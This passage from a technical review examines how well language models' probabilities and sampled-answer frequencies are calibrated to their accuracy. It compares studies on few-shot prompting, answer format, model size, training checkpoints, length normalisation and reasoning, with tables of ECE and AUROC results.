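He and colleagues tested base models from the Llama and Llama 2 families, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on seven tasks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, LogiQA, HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible ending to a passage), OpenbookQA (elementary science), CivilComments (spotting toxic comments) and IMDB (judging whether a film review is positive). They turned every task into multiple-choice questions with lettered answers and ran each with no examples and with five, or fewer for IMDB when five reviews would not fit in the prompt. They used the raw probability of the most likely letter as the model's confidence.

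They also compared two ways of writing the letters. In the plain format, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model has to produce "A". In the other, the prompt ends with "Answer: (", which already supplies most of the format. The probability that the model would have opened the bracket itself roughly measures the format part, since a model that opens a bracket there is very likely to continue with a letter.

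On MMLU with plain letters, five examples corrected the base models' underconfidence. The letters' total probability rose, and confidence matched accuracy well. In the bracket format, the bracket's probability followed a similar pattern to that total, but confidence and calibration changed less between zero and five examples, as expected if the examples mainly affect the part of the probability that depends on format.

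The base models' ECE, averaged over all tasks and both formats, was much lower with five examples than with none, especially for the large models. Examples had little effect on the calibration of the post-trained models. He et al. conclude that examples mainly establish the format and preserve the model's uncertainty about the answer, which is already well calibrated.

### How far the answer part stays the same

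To test the role of format more directly, He and colleagues trained Llama 13B on a simple task, judging whether two questions are duplicates, and computed the loss only on the opening bracket. This rewarded the model for replying in the right format but not for choosing the right letter. On MMLU without examples, the trained model's accuracy, confidence and ECE were close to those of the original model with five examples. Training on the letters instead made the model overconfident.

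However, training on the bracket also affected the letters' probabilities, and He and colleagues accept that the two kinds of token only roughly estimate the two parts.

The results suggest that examples may change the answer part but leave it fairly well calibrated. The claim that examples preserve the answer part is too strong if taken literally, because the base models' accuracy also changed between zero and five examples. The format part cannot change which letter comes top, so the examples must have changed the answer part on at least some questions. He and colleagues also tried three sets of examples in the bracket format. All three teach the same format, but on some tasks the ECE depended on which set was used. This effect was smallest for the large base models.

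Tests without examples support this weaker claim. With rescaled letter probabilities and a prompt ending in the colon, the nine base models in *Mind the Gap* had an ECE of at most 3.1% on MMLU, so there was little error left for examples to correct.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, measured the format part separately, as the total probability of all the listed options. They tested three base models (OPT 30B and two versions of GPT-3) and three post-trained ones, with zero, one, two, four and eight examples. With lettered options, one example brought the total close to 100% for every model. Accuracy changed fairly little as they added examples.

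The results also show that an answer's format and its correctness depend on different parts of the prompt. On MMLU, listing the options without the question raised their total probability from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised that total by only three more points but raised accuracy by 12 points.

The answer part can change even when accuracy stays flat, because a model can become more or less confident in the same top answer. If one lettered example is enough to establish the format, any later change in calibration must come almost entirely from the answer part.

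### The gain that Kadavath and colleagues found

On BIG-Bench, Kadavath and colleagues found that five examples improved calibration. They drew examples at random from the same task as the question, but for MMLU they ignored subject boundaries, so a law question could follow examples from biology and chemistry. A model can learn the format from such examples, but very little about law.

Some or all of the improvement on BIG-Bench could come from the format part if the confidences were raw probabilities, but all of it must come from the answer part if they were rescaled. An improvement in the answer part is plausible, since many BIG-Bench tasks are unusual and a few worked examples make it clearer what each task requires.

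### When a few examples make calibration worse

In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) dispute that calibration improves steadily as examples are added. They tested Llama base models of 7 billion to 30 billion parameters with zero to eight examples, and found that calibration tended to get worse with the first few examples before it got better. *Calibrate to Discriminate* (2024), a paper on prompting, reports that accuracy and calibration error can rise together when there are fewer than about four examples.

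An earlier abstract, also titled *A Study on the Calibration of In-Context Learning*, said that the trade-off between accuracy and calibration may get worse with more examples and with larger models. It did not mention a later recovery.

The three studies differ in several ways:

| Study | Base models | How the model answers | Numbers of examples compared | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
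| Kadavath and colleagues | 800 million to 52 billion parameters | Letter | 0 and 5 | Better |
| He and colleagues | Llama and Llama 2, 7 billion to 70 billion | Letter | 0 and 5 | Better |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama, 7 billion to 30 billion | Word, or answer after written reasoning | 0 to 8 | Worse at first, then better |

The choice of model probably explains little of the disagreement between the last two studies, because both used the first Llama family. The number of examples may explain more, because comparing zero examples with five would miss a rise in error that appears at one or two and is gone by five.

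The type of answer matters as well. In classification tasks such as SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, each example has one of the same few labels. *Calibrate to Discriminate* lists three biases that Zhao and co-workers identified in such prompts in 2021. Models favour the label most common among the examples, the label that appeared most recently, and labels made of common tokens.

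The first of these biases could produce the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found. Suppose two labels are equally common and a researcher picks examples at random. One example always shows only one label, two examples do so half of the time, four do so 12.5% of the time, and eight do so less than 1% of the time. A prompt with very few examples is therefore likely to misrepresent how common each label is.

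*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) provides evidence that prompts do distort label frequencies. It examined 12 text classification tasks and 12 models with 774 million to 33 billion parameters. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given a text is proportional to

$$P(\text{label}) \times P(\text{text} \mid \text{label})$$

The paper finds that the model's estimate of how well a text fits each label is good, but its estimate of how common each label is is shifted away from the true frequencies. Suppose the prompt makes a model treat 80% of reviews as positive when the true share is 50%. A review whose wording fits both labels equally well then gets a probability of 0.8 for "positive". Dividing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" by 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, then rescaling them to sum to 1, gives the correct 0.5 for each.

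The paper estimates the shifted frequencies by having the model generate text from the prompt. Correcting for them improved classification by up to 27 points on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every label equal weight. This improvement is a problem for the view that examples leave the answer part in place, at least on tasks with fixed labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues, whose tasks had different options for each question, warn that examples may matter more when the options are always the same.

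Fixed labels cannot be the whole explanation, because He and colleagues also tested models on film reviews and toxic comments, where the two options never change. They presented these as lettered questions that listed both options, so the prompt showed both labels even when all its examples had the same answer.

Normalisation could also contribute. Without examples, a base model may divide its probability between "positive", "good", "great" and many other continuations. If Zhang and colleagues used raw probabilities, this spread could have hidden overconfidence until the first example shifted probability onto the labels. It is unclear whether they rescaled the labels' probabilities to sum to one, so this explanation is a guess. Two of the paper's tables also give different results for SST-2 and for CB, a set of questions about whether one statement follows from another, so the size of the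 effect on those datasets is uncertain.

On tasks with written reasoning, once a model has written several steps that point to one answer, it usually assigns that answer a probability close to 1, whether or not the steps are correct. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory does not predict calibration here, so poor results on these tasks do not contradict the good results on questions that the model answers directly.

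### Newer tests

Two papers from 2026 also found that examples do not reliably improve calibration, but neither closely tests the base models discussed here. *FewMMBench* (2026) tested Qwen models that take images as well as text, with and without instruction tuning, a form of post-training. It compared prompts with no examples to prompts with four or eight. The models gave their correct answers a lower probability on average when the prompt included examples.

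That result alone is weak evidence about calibration. If a model is overconfident, lower confidence in its correct answers could be part of an improvement. Checking this requires comparing the model's confidence in all its answers with the share that are right.

In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) found that adding examples usually raised accuracy but changed ECE erratically. On a task of deciding when to call an external tool, ECE rose while accuracy stayed stable. The models they name are post-trained, so these results fit He and colleagues' finding that examples do little to improve the calibration of such models.

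Dhar and colleagues also used the examples to correct the model's confidence. As the model reads the prompt, it makes a prediction for each example before it reaches the correct label, so 20 examples provide 20 tests of whether its confidence is justified. A separate network with 0.61 million parameters uses the results to estimate the probability that the model's next answer is right. To make this network rely on the evidence in the prompt, the researchers trained it on other models and tasks and counted only its estimates after at least five examples.

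The correction reduced the average ECE of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 12.2% to 4.5% with randomly chosen examples. Some of this gain may come from the network generally lowering confidence, since it learned from mostly overconfident models. But the correction also beat a method that fits a single temperature to each prompt's examples, which suggests that the pattern of right and wrong predictions contains information about calibration that the model does not fully use.

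## Model size and amount of training

Several studies found that larger base models are better calibrated, and that a model's calibration improves during pretraining. Others found that increasing size makes no difference to calibration or worsens it. Some of this disagreement arises because these latter results come mostly from fine-tuned models, which researchers had trained further on a particular task.

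### Evidence that larger models are better calibrated

On BIG-Bench, the ECE of Kadavath and colleagues' base models fell as size rose from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, both with lettered options and in the True/False format. All four models trained on 850 billion tokens, so differences in the amount of text cannot explain the trend. For the models trained to predict P(IK), calibration error on trivia questions also fell as size rose.

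Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) made an earlier comparison in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, using two sizes of T5. T5 learns to fill in missing pieces of text, so it is pretrained but is not a base model in the strict sense. UnifiedQA is T5 fine-tuned on many question-answering datasets. Jiang and colleagues gave the models a question with its options, calculated the probability of each option's full text, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. They calculated ECE over all the options, not only the top answer. They tested the models on MMLU and on a group of other multiple-choice datasets, and averaged the results across that group.

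| Model | Fine-tuned on questions | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 3B | No | 31.3% | 23.1% | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| T5 11B | No | 35.9% | 20.6% | 27.4% | 23.5% |
| UnifiedQA 3B | Yes | 76.9% | 9.5% | 43.7% | 22.2% |
| UnifiedQA 11B | Yes | 81.6% | 6.7% | 47.9% | 17.5% |

The larger model had a lower ECE in all four comparisons, but the improvement was small for plain T5. Size mattered less than other differences between models. BART, which has only 0.4 billion parameters, had an ECE of 22.5% on the other sets, slightly lower than T5 3B's.

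Zhu and colleagues tested a much wider range of sizes, using the eight Pythia models, which have from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia is suited to comparing sizes because its developers trained every model on the same text in the same order. The tests included ordinary text, MMLU with five worked examples, and a test of factual knowledge. For the factual test, they took 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text with the names of people, places and other entities marked, and had the models predict the first token of a name.

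Model size made little difference on ordinary text, but on the names, larger models were clearly more accurate and better calibrated. On MMLU, all eight models did only slightly better than guessing, yet the ECE fell steadily from the smallest model to the largest.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other families. The ECE also fell steadily with size for Llama 2, OPT and FLAN-T5, a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions. The first Llama family had exceptions to this trend, so the researchers cautioned that factors other than size may affect it.

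### More training at the same size

To study the amount of training separately, Zhu and colleagues followed the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They used checkpoints at 256 and 512 steps, then roughly doubled the number of steps each time up to the last checkpoint at 143,000.

On the names, the earliest checkpoints were almost always wrong, regardless of their confidence, and further training greatly improved calibration. On MMLU, accuracy barely rose, but the ECE kept falling until the last checkpoint, where it rose again.

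Zhu and colleagues suggest that this final rise may be a sign of overfitting. However, the model's ECE on held-out ordinary text stayed low to the end, which makes overfitting less likely. Another possible explanation is that when a model is nearly guessing, its confidence depends mostly on which letters it favours, and this can change between checkpoints.

The ECE also fell during pretraining in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which trained models on artificial languages generated by formal grammars.

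Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested checkpoints of three newer base models, Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B, on TriviaQA and on questions from the quiz show Jeopardy. They measured confidence as the probability of the model's top answer, summed over its different wordings. Olmo 3 7B had an AUROC of 0.884 on TriviaQA and 0.873 on Jeopardy, while Olmo 3 32B had 0.903 and 0.893. The larger model has more than four times as many parameters but was only slightly better at ranking its answers. Because AUROC measures only ranking, these figures don't show whether the larger model is also better calibrated.

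Wang and colleagues also examined whether a model's confidence changes with its knowledge. They selected TriviaQA questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another answered wrongly. If confidence depended only on a question's difficulty, it would be the same at both checkpoints. Their results imply that confidence was higher at the checkpoint that answered correctly about 65% of the time for Olmo 3 7B and 68% for Olmo 3 32B, compared with 50% by chance. These figures weight facts learned and lost equally, so a general rise in confidence during training cannot produce them.

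Confidence therefore follows changes in knowledge only loosely. When Wang and colleagues reused an earlier checkpoint's confidences for the later checkpoints' answers, the AUROC over all TriviaQA questions was still 0.83 for the smaller model and 0.85 for the larger. Most of a model's ability to rank its answers comes from differences that persist between questions as training continues.

### Base models that show no benefit from size

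Nakkiran and colleagues found no trend in calibration with model size when they tested base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on questions without answer options. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. The questions came from two mathematical sets, GSM8K and a harder set of mostly competition problems, and two factual sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The SimpleQA questions were chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models.

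When base models answered with a short phrase or a sentence, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, because many developers don't publish how they trained their models. Their plots therefore compare more capable models with less capable ones, and differences between model families could obscure a weak effect of size within one family. But a trend as strong as the one in the Pythia models' MMLU results should have been visible.

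One small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, was an exception and was poorly calibrated when it answered GSM8K questions in full sentences. It was also poor at predicting its own answers, even after Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights to do so. This fits their theory that a model must be able to predict its own answer to be calibrated. If the theory is right, size matters only where a larger model can make this prediction and a smaller one can't.

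### Fine-tuned models that become overconfident

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* that pretrained models do not learn to become calibrated during fine-tuning, which the paper calls training. They fine-tuned T5 and RoBERTa, another model that fills in missing words, to classify text by sentiment, by topic, and by whether one sentence follows from another. They varied six factors, including the number of training steps, the amount of data and model size.

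They describe two stages of training. In the first, accuracy and confidence both rise but at different speeds, so the ECE goes up and down. In the second, accuracy levels off while confidence continues to rise, so the ECE rises too. Larger models fit the training data more closely, so greater size can have the same effect as longer training. On a set of questions from Yahoo, where accuracy had levelled off, larger models had a higher ECE.

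The resulting overconfidence can be severe. After fine-tuning on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, T5 was right on 86.5% of new pairs, and its average confidence was 94.9%. On ANLI, a harder set of the same kind, it was right on only 31.3%, but its average confidence was 85.6%.

Chen and colleagues also found that confidence in wrong answers always rose with model size. This is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it seems. Suppose a smaller model gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, while a larger model gives every answer 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the larger model is more confident in its wrong answers.

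Other studies of fine-tuned models had mixed results. According to *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023), Dan and Roth found in 2021 that smaller models gave more reliable predictions. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) found that larger models were better calibrated on commonsense reasoning when the test questions resembled the training data, but not on its other tasks.

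These findings don't contradict the results for base models, because longer pretraining mostly uses new text, while longer fine-tuning usually repeats the same labelled examples. The overconfident image classifiers of Guo and colleagues were also trained repeatedly on the same labelled examples.

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation for the disagreement. Models were still far from their best possible accuracy on BIG-Bench, they argue, so larger models gained enough accuracy to justify their higher confidence. They think the ECE would rise with size once accuracy stopped improving. The Pythia results show that this does not apply to base models in general, since the ECE on MMLU fell with size even though accuracy hardly changed.

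### The accuracy ceiling on overconfidence

A more accurate model has less room to be overconfident. Confidence can't exceed 1, so

$$\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy} \le 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

A model with 60% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 0.40, and one with 90% accuracy by at most 0.10. If two models are both certain of every answer, the more accurate one will therefore have the lower ECE, even though neither model's confidence indicates which of its answers are right.

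If this ceiling explains the benefit of size, calibration error should fall as accuracy rises among overconfident models, but not among models whose errors are far below the ceiling. Nakkiran and colleagues observed both patterns. Among overconfident combinations of model and answer style, most of which involved post-trained models, they saw little relationship between accuracy and calibration error beyond what the ceiling imposes. They saw no relationship between the two among base models that answered directly.

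The ceiling also explains part of the improvement in UnifiedQA. Because Jiang and colleagues averaged over all the options, their ceiling on four-option questions is half as high. If a model puts all its probability on one option, that option is off by 1 − accuracy. The other three options are together off by the same amount, so the average over the four is

$$\frac{2 \times (1 - \text{accuracy})}{4} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy}}{2}$$

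| Model on MMLU | Ceiling | ECE | ECE as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 3B | 36.6% | 24.8% | 68% |
| T5 11B | 36.3% | 23.5% | 65% |
| UnifiedQA 3B | 28.2% | 22.2% | 79% |
| UnifiedQA 11B | 26.1% | 17.5% | 67% |

If UnifiedQA 11B had stayed at 79% of its ceiling, its ECE would have been about 20.5%, so the lower ceiling explains about a third of the improvement over the 3B model.

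The ceiling explains almost nothing about the Pythia models' results on MMLU, because their accuracy, and therefore the ceiling, was nearly the same at every size. It also can't explain much of the trend between models that are already well calibrated. For example, a model with 60% accuracy and an ECE of 2% is far below its ceiling of 40%.

### Following the answer format

Larger models may also look better calibrated because they are more likely to answer with a letter, which makes their raw probabilities look less underconfident. If so, the benefit of size should shrink when the format is easy to follow or when researchers rescale the letters' probabilities.

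The MMLU results in *Mind the Gap*, which used rescaled probabilities, support a broader version of this explanation. In four of its model families, the paper tested a smaller and a larger model of the same or a similar generation. The larger model was better calibrated in all four when the prompt ended with a space. When it ended with the colon, the larger model was better calibrated for Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 but slightly worse for Llama 3.1 and Mistral. An unusual prompt can therefore make larger models better calibrated than smaller ones, and this advantage largely disappears when the prompt resembles ordinary text. The effect occurs even with rescaling, which suggests that an unfamiliar format also disturbs how a small model divides its probability among the answer letters.

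Zhu and colleagues found that the larger Pythia models had lower confidence on MMLU than the smaller ones. This doesn't fit the simpler version of the explanation, in which small models put too little probability on the letters, because confidence would then rise with size as models learn to reply with a letter.

### Hedging by models that are nearly guessing

A weak model can be well calibrated if its confidence is also low. Suppose a model answers 26% of four-option questions correctly, with an average confidence of 45%. It is overconfident by 19 percentage points. If it spreads its probability more evenly and its average confidence falls to 30%, the gap shrinks to four points, although it answers no more questions correctly.

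Larger Pythia models had lower confidences on MMLU, and these fell in a narrower range. Learning that each of the four answer letters is correct about equally often would be enough to produce this pattern, though Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more aware of what they can't do.

If a model's ECE is low only because of hedging, its confidence should hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. Hedging can't be the whole explanation for Olmo 3 7B on trivia, where the AUROC was 0.884. It could be for the Pythia models on MMLU, where an AUROC would be more informative than the ECE.

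Weak models don't always hedge. T5 3B answered only 27% of MMLU questions correctly, and its ECE was 24.8%. Jiang and colleagues found that most of its confidences on the other question sets were close to 0 or 1. Hedging therefore explains how a small model can be calibrated, but not why only some small models are.

### How often a model has practised

The theory of local loss optimality suggests another explanation, that a model may need more parameters or more training before it learns to correct its probabilities on exam questions with lettered answers, because they are much rarer in training text than ordinary prose.

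If this is right, size and training should matter least on ordinary text and more on rarer kinds, as Zhu and colleagues found. A small model should also be able to make up for its size by training on more text. Wang and colleagues' models were trained on trillions of tokens, and Kadavath and colleagues' models on 850 billion. If other recent small models were also trained on trillions of tokens, the extra text could explain why many of them are about as well calibrated as large ones, while the small models of 2022 were not.

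The entropy error that Cao and colleagues measured in long generated prose shrinks only slowly as models grow, possibly because some corrections are hard to learn at any size.

The best test of this explanation would compare several sizes of model at several points in training. This is possible with Pythia, which has 154 checkpoints for each of its eight sizes. Zhu and colleagues tested the different sizes only at the end of training, and different amounts of training only at 1.4 billion parameters, so their results cannot show how much extra training a small model would need to match a large one. The comparison would also need easier questions than MMLU's, because Pythia models' accuracy on MMLU is close to chance, and a model can then achieve a low ECE just by giving every option about the same probability.

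## Whole short answers: string probability and answer frequency

Most questions have no lettered options, and a model can word its answer in many ways. The two main ways to measure the model's confidence in such an answer are multiplying the probabilities of its tokens and sampling many answers to count how many agree.

### The probability of a string

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the sequence likelihood, which is the probability that the model writes exactly this answer:

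$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here *x* is the question and $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the answer. The last token should be an end marker, such as a line break. Without it, the probability of "Paris" would include the probabilities of all longer answers that begin with "Paris".

No token probability is greater than 1, so their product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of three tokens has a probability of 0.86, and an answer of 30 tokens has a probability of 0.21. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) describes this fall as exponential in the length. The low probability is correct for the exact wording, but a sentence that contains the right word is as right as the word alone, so sequence likelihood understates confidence in long answers.

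The usual remedy is length normalisation, for which *MARS* (2024) gives the formula

$$\tilde{P}(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)^{1/n}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and the reciprocal of the answer's perplexity. In the example, it is 0.95 for both answers.

The normalised score is no longer a probability. Suppose a model can give only four answers when asked for the capital of France. The table counts each word as one token and leaves out the token that ends the answer.

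| Answer | Tokens | Probability | Length-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "It's Paris" | 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| "The capital is Paris" | 4 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| "Lyon" | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The probabilities add up to 1, but the scores add up to 1.71, and the least likely answer has the highest score. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls length normalisation an ad-hoc solution. According to *Semantic Uncertainty*, it amounts to assuming that an answer's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length, which is only sometimes roughly true.

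Averaging can also hide a model's uncertainty about the one token that matters. Suppose a model answers with a person's full name, giving the first name a probability of 0.30 and the surname that follows a probability close to 1. The sequence likelihood is 0.30, but the length-normalised score is 0.55, and the ordinary average of the two probabilities, which some researchers use instead, is 0.65. Including the easy surname in the average roughly doubles the model's apparent confidence.

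One can still check whether such scores match accuracy, as with any number between 0 and 1. But the argument that pretraining leads to calibration is about probabilities, so it gives no reason to expect these scores to match accuracy.

### Several wordings of one answer

Three of the four answers in the table mean Paris. The most likely string has a probability of 0.5, but the model's confidence in that meaning is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. If 80% of its answers to such questions are right, the model is calibrated over meanings, but the probability of its most likely string makes it look underconfident by 30 percentage points.

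The most likely string can give a different answer from the one the model would write most often. If "Lyon" had a probability of 0.3 and three wordings of "Paris" had 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, the most likely string would be "Lyon", although the model would write some version of "Paris" 70% of the time.

In real models too, an answer's probability can depend heavily on its wording. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a question about a man who has practised for his driving test for months. The correct option, "devoted", had a probability of only 0.04, while the paraphrase "dedicated" had 0.94. To reduce this problem, they paraphrased each option by translating it into another language and back, then added up the probabilities of all the versions, which improved calibration. This works when a question comes with a list of options. They left out questions with free-form answers because a correct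 answer in different words is hard to mark.

*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists three reasons why sequence likelihood can differ from the probability of a particular answer. Adding up the probabilities of every possible wording of the answer takes too much computation. Text-generation software often changes the probabilities, for example by lowering the temperature or cutting off unlikely tokens. A model may also assign some probability to texts that never end.

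### How well string probability works on factual questions

Cole and colleagues tested PaLM, a pretrained Google model, with four solved questions in each prompt. The questions came from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. More than half of the search queries are ambiguous, according to an earlier study that they cite, so they kept only the unambiguous ones. They compared sequence likelihood with three measures based on ten sampled answers:

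| Measure of confidence | Natural Questions: AUROC | Natural Questions: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | TriviaQA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.843 | 14.1% | 0.826 | 20.5% |
| Share of samples that match the model's answer | 0.830 | 10.3% | 0.844 | 5.2% |
| How few different answers the samples contain | 0.814 | 15.2% | 0.829 | 8.0% |
| P(True), with the samples in the prompt | 0.712 | 24.2% | 0.740 | 19.9% |

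Sequence likelihood ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as agreement between samples did, but it was worse calibrated, especially on TriviaQA. This would be expected if splitting probability between wordings of an answer lowers most confidences without changing their order much. Cole and colleagues suggest that the difference was also large on TriviaQA because they did not remove its ambiguous questions.

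Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) got mixed results with length normalisation in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*. They compared the length-normalised score with the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most frequent one. They used the two sets above and HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine at least two facts.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, length-normalised score | ECE, share of samples |
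|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73.8% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Natural Questions | 40.5% | 18.9% | 14.3% |
| HotpotQA | 29.8% | 25.0% | 20.7% |

Most of the errors were overconfidence. The ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so the average length-normalised score was at least 70% on TriviaQA and at most 55% on HotpotQA. If it was close to 55% on HotpotQA, as the overconfidence suggests, it was roughly 15 to 23 points lower than on TriviaQA, while accuracy was 44 points lower. The score responds too weakly to difficulty, and its good calibration on TriviaQA may be partly luck. Predictable tokens, like the surname in the earlier example, could cause this by keeping the score high when the model is unsure.

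Si and colleagues used code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, and don't say whether it had any post-training, so this test may not show how well calibrated base models are. They also counted an answer as right only if it matched the answer key exactly, which makes any model look more overconfident than it is.

Newer open models show the same contrast between question sets. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the ordinary average of the token probabilities and found that the base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Olmo 2 were often well calibrated on TriviaQA. They then had 7- and 8-billion-parameter base models from these families score answers written by the same model's post-trained version. The ECE was 3% to 11% on TriviaQA but 23% to 32% on Natural Questions. On two other sets of factual questions, WebQuestions and SQuAD, it was 16% to 20% and 21% to 32%, respectively.

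These errors measure the base models' calibration only indirectly, because a base model might have given a different answer or worded it differently. Ambiguous questions may also account for some of the error on Natural Questions, since a model can be rightly confident in its answer to one reading of a question and be marked wrong because the answer key is based on another. Still, both studies show that good results for averaged token probabilities on TriviaQA do not carry over to other factual questions.

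### Answer frequency

Drawing many answers avoids the problems of length and wording. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used this method to make models more accurate, drawing many solutions to the same problem and taking the most common final answer. The share of solutions that agreed correlated with accuracy, so the paper proposed using agreement to measure uncertainty.

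Nakkiran and colleagues measure answer frequency in four steps:

1. Draw 50 answers to the same question at temperature 1.
2. Reduce each answer to a short standard form, so that "It's Paris" becomes "paris".
3. Put answers with the same meaning in one group.
4. Take the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the 50 as the confidence.

In the example, about 40 of the 50 answers would mean Paris, so the confidence would be about 0.8. With more and more samples, the share approaches the total probability of all strings in the largest group:

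$$\text{confidence} = \max_k \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{group } k} P(z \mid x)$$

Sampling therefore estimates a sum that has too many terms to calculate. With 50 samples, an estimate of 0.8 typically misses the true value by about six percentage points. The estimate is also biased slightly upward when many answers are about equally likely. If a model gives ten answers a probability of 10% each, the largest group will contain about 17% of the samples on average, because some answer always comes up more often than the others. This bias makes a model look slightly overconfident on questions where it is mostly guessing.

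Answer frequency also depends on the sampling temperature. At temperature 1, it estimates the model's own probabilities, while a lower temperature exaggerates the lead of the most likely answer. If a calibrated model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the top answer would make up 69% of the samples at a temperature of 0.5, which Cole and colleagues used, and 64% at 0.7, which Si and colleagues used. Their results therefore describe a sharpened version of each model. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, report that a fixed temperature leads to systematic errors in the calibration of confidence in meaning.

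### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues found no effect of model size in experiments comprising more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models. They tested 28 base models as well as post-trained models, many of which were overconfident. Each evaluation used up to 10,000 questions from GSM8K, TriviaQA, SimpleQA or OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mostly of competition problems.

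Every prompt contained five solved questions, which also showed the model what style of answer to give. One of the GSM8K examples asks how much Weng, who earns $12 an hour for babysitting, earned for 50 minutes of work. The three styles were:

- a word, phrase or number, such as "10"
- a sentence, such as "Weng earned only $10 yesterday"
- written reasoning followed by the answer, in which the model first works out that Weng earns $0.20 a minute and then multiplies by 50

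The researchers used the reasoning style only for the two mathematical sets. For the sentence style, they varied the structure of the example sentences so that the models would word their answers in many ways. Some models, especially Qwen models, wrote out their reasoning even when the examples contained only a number, so the researchers discarded short-style mathematics answers longer than 15 characters.

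They measured calibration with a smoothed ECE whose fixed smoothing width makes it comparable to an ordinary ECE with bins five percentage points wide.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four sets when they answered in a word or a sentence. On OpenMathInstruct-2, for example, the base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 1.7% and 3.1% in these two styles.

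Answering in sentences is the harder test of whether a model's confidence in meaning is calibrated. The model spreads its probability over many strings, so the probability of any one string would be far too low to measure its confidence in the answer. Confidence in the grouped answers was still calibrated, as Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts for any grouping whose outcome the model can easily predict.

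The result is also more convincing because answer frequency was calibrated both on trivia and on the harder questions in SimpleQA. The length-normalised score in Si and colleagues' test was well calibrated only on the easiest of three question sets. However, every prompt in these experiments included five examples, so the experiments don't show how well answer frequency works without them.

### When the model reasons first

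The same base models became underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. For the three Qwen3 models, the calibration error on OpenMathInstruct-2 rose to between 20% and 23%.

Reasoning makes models more accurate, but they can still be underconfident. This happens because the most common answer is usually right even when it has only a modest lead. Another GSM8K example asks how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. Suppose a model writes 50 solutions, of which 30 arrive at the correct answer, 72. The other 20 make different mistakes and end in 24, 96, 60 and other numbers. The most common answer is correct, but its share is only 60%. If the same happens on every question, the model's accuracy by majority vote is 100% and its average confidence is 60%, so it is underconfident by 40 percentage points.

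Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but was only a weak plurality of the answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* shows the same effect. On GSM8K without worked examples, a single solution from the 540-billion-parameter PaLM was right 43% of the time, while the most common answer among 40 solutions was right 69% of the time.

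The difference from direct answers probably comes from the kind of mistake. A model that has learned a wrong date will give it in most samples, so voting can't correct it. Slips in a calculation tend to differ between samples, so a wrong answer is rarely more common than the right one. A confidence of 60% is calibrated only if the most common answer is wrong on 40% of such questions, which requires mistakes that recur from sample to sample.

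Pretraining probably leaves this underconfidence in place because, as Nakkiran and colleagues expected from their theory, a model can't predict its final answer before it has reasoned.

Whether a reasoning model looks underconfident or overconfident also depends on where we measure its confidence. In the clips problem, 20 of the 50 solutions end with a wrong number. If the model is almost certain of the final number in every solution, it is overconfident by about 40 points. The vote over the same 50 solutions is underconfident by 40 points. Results from the two methods are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and questions.

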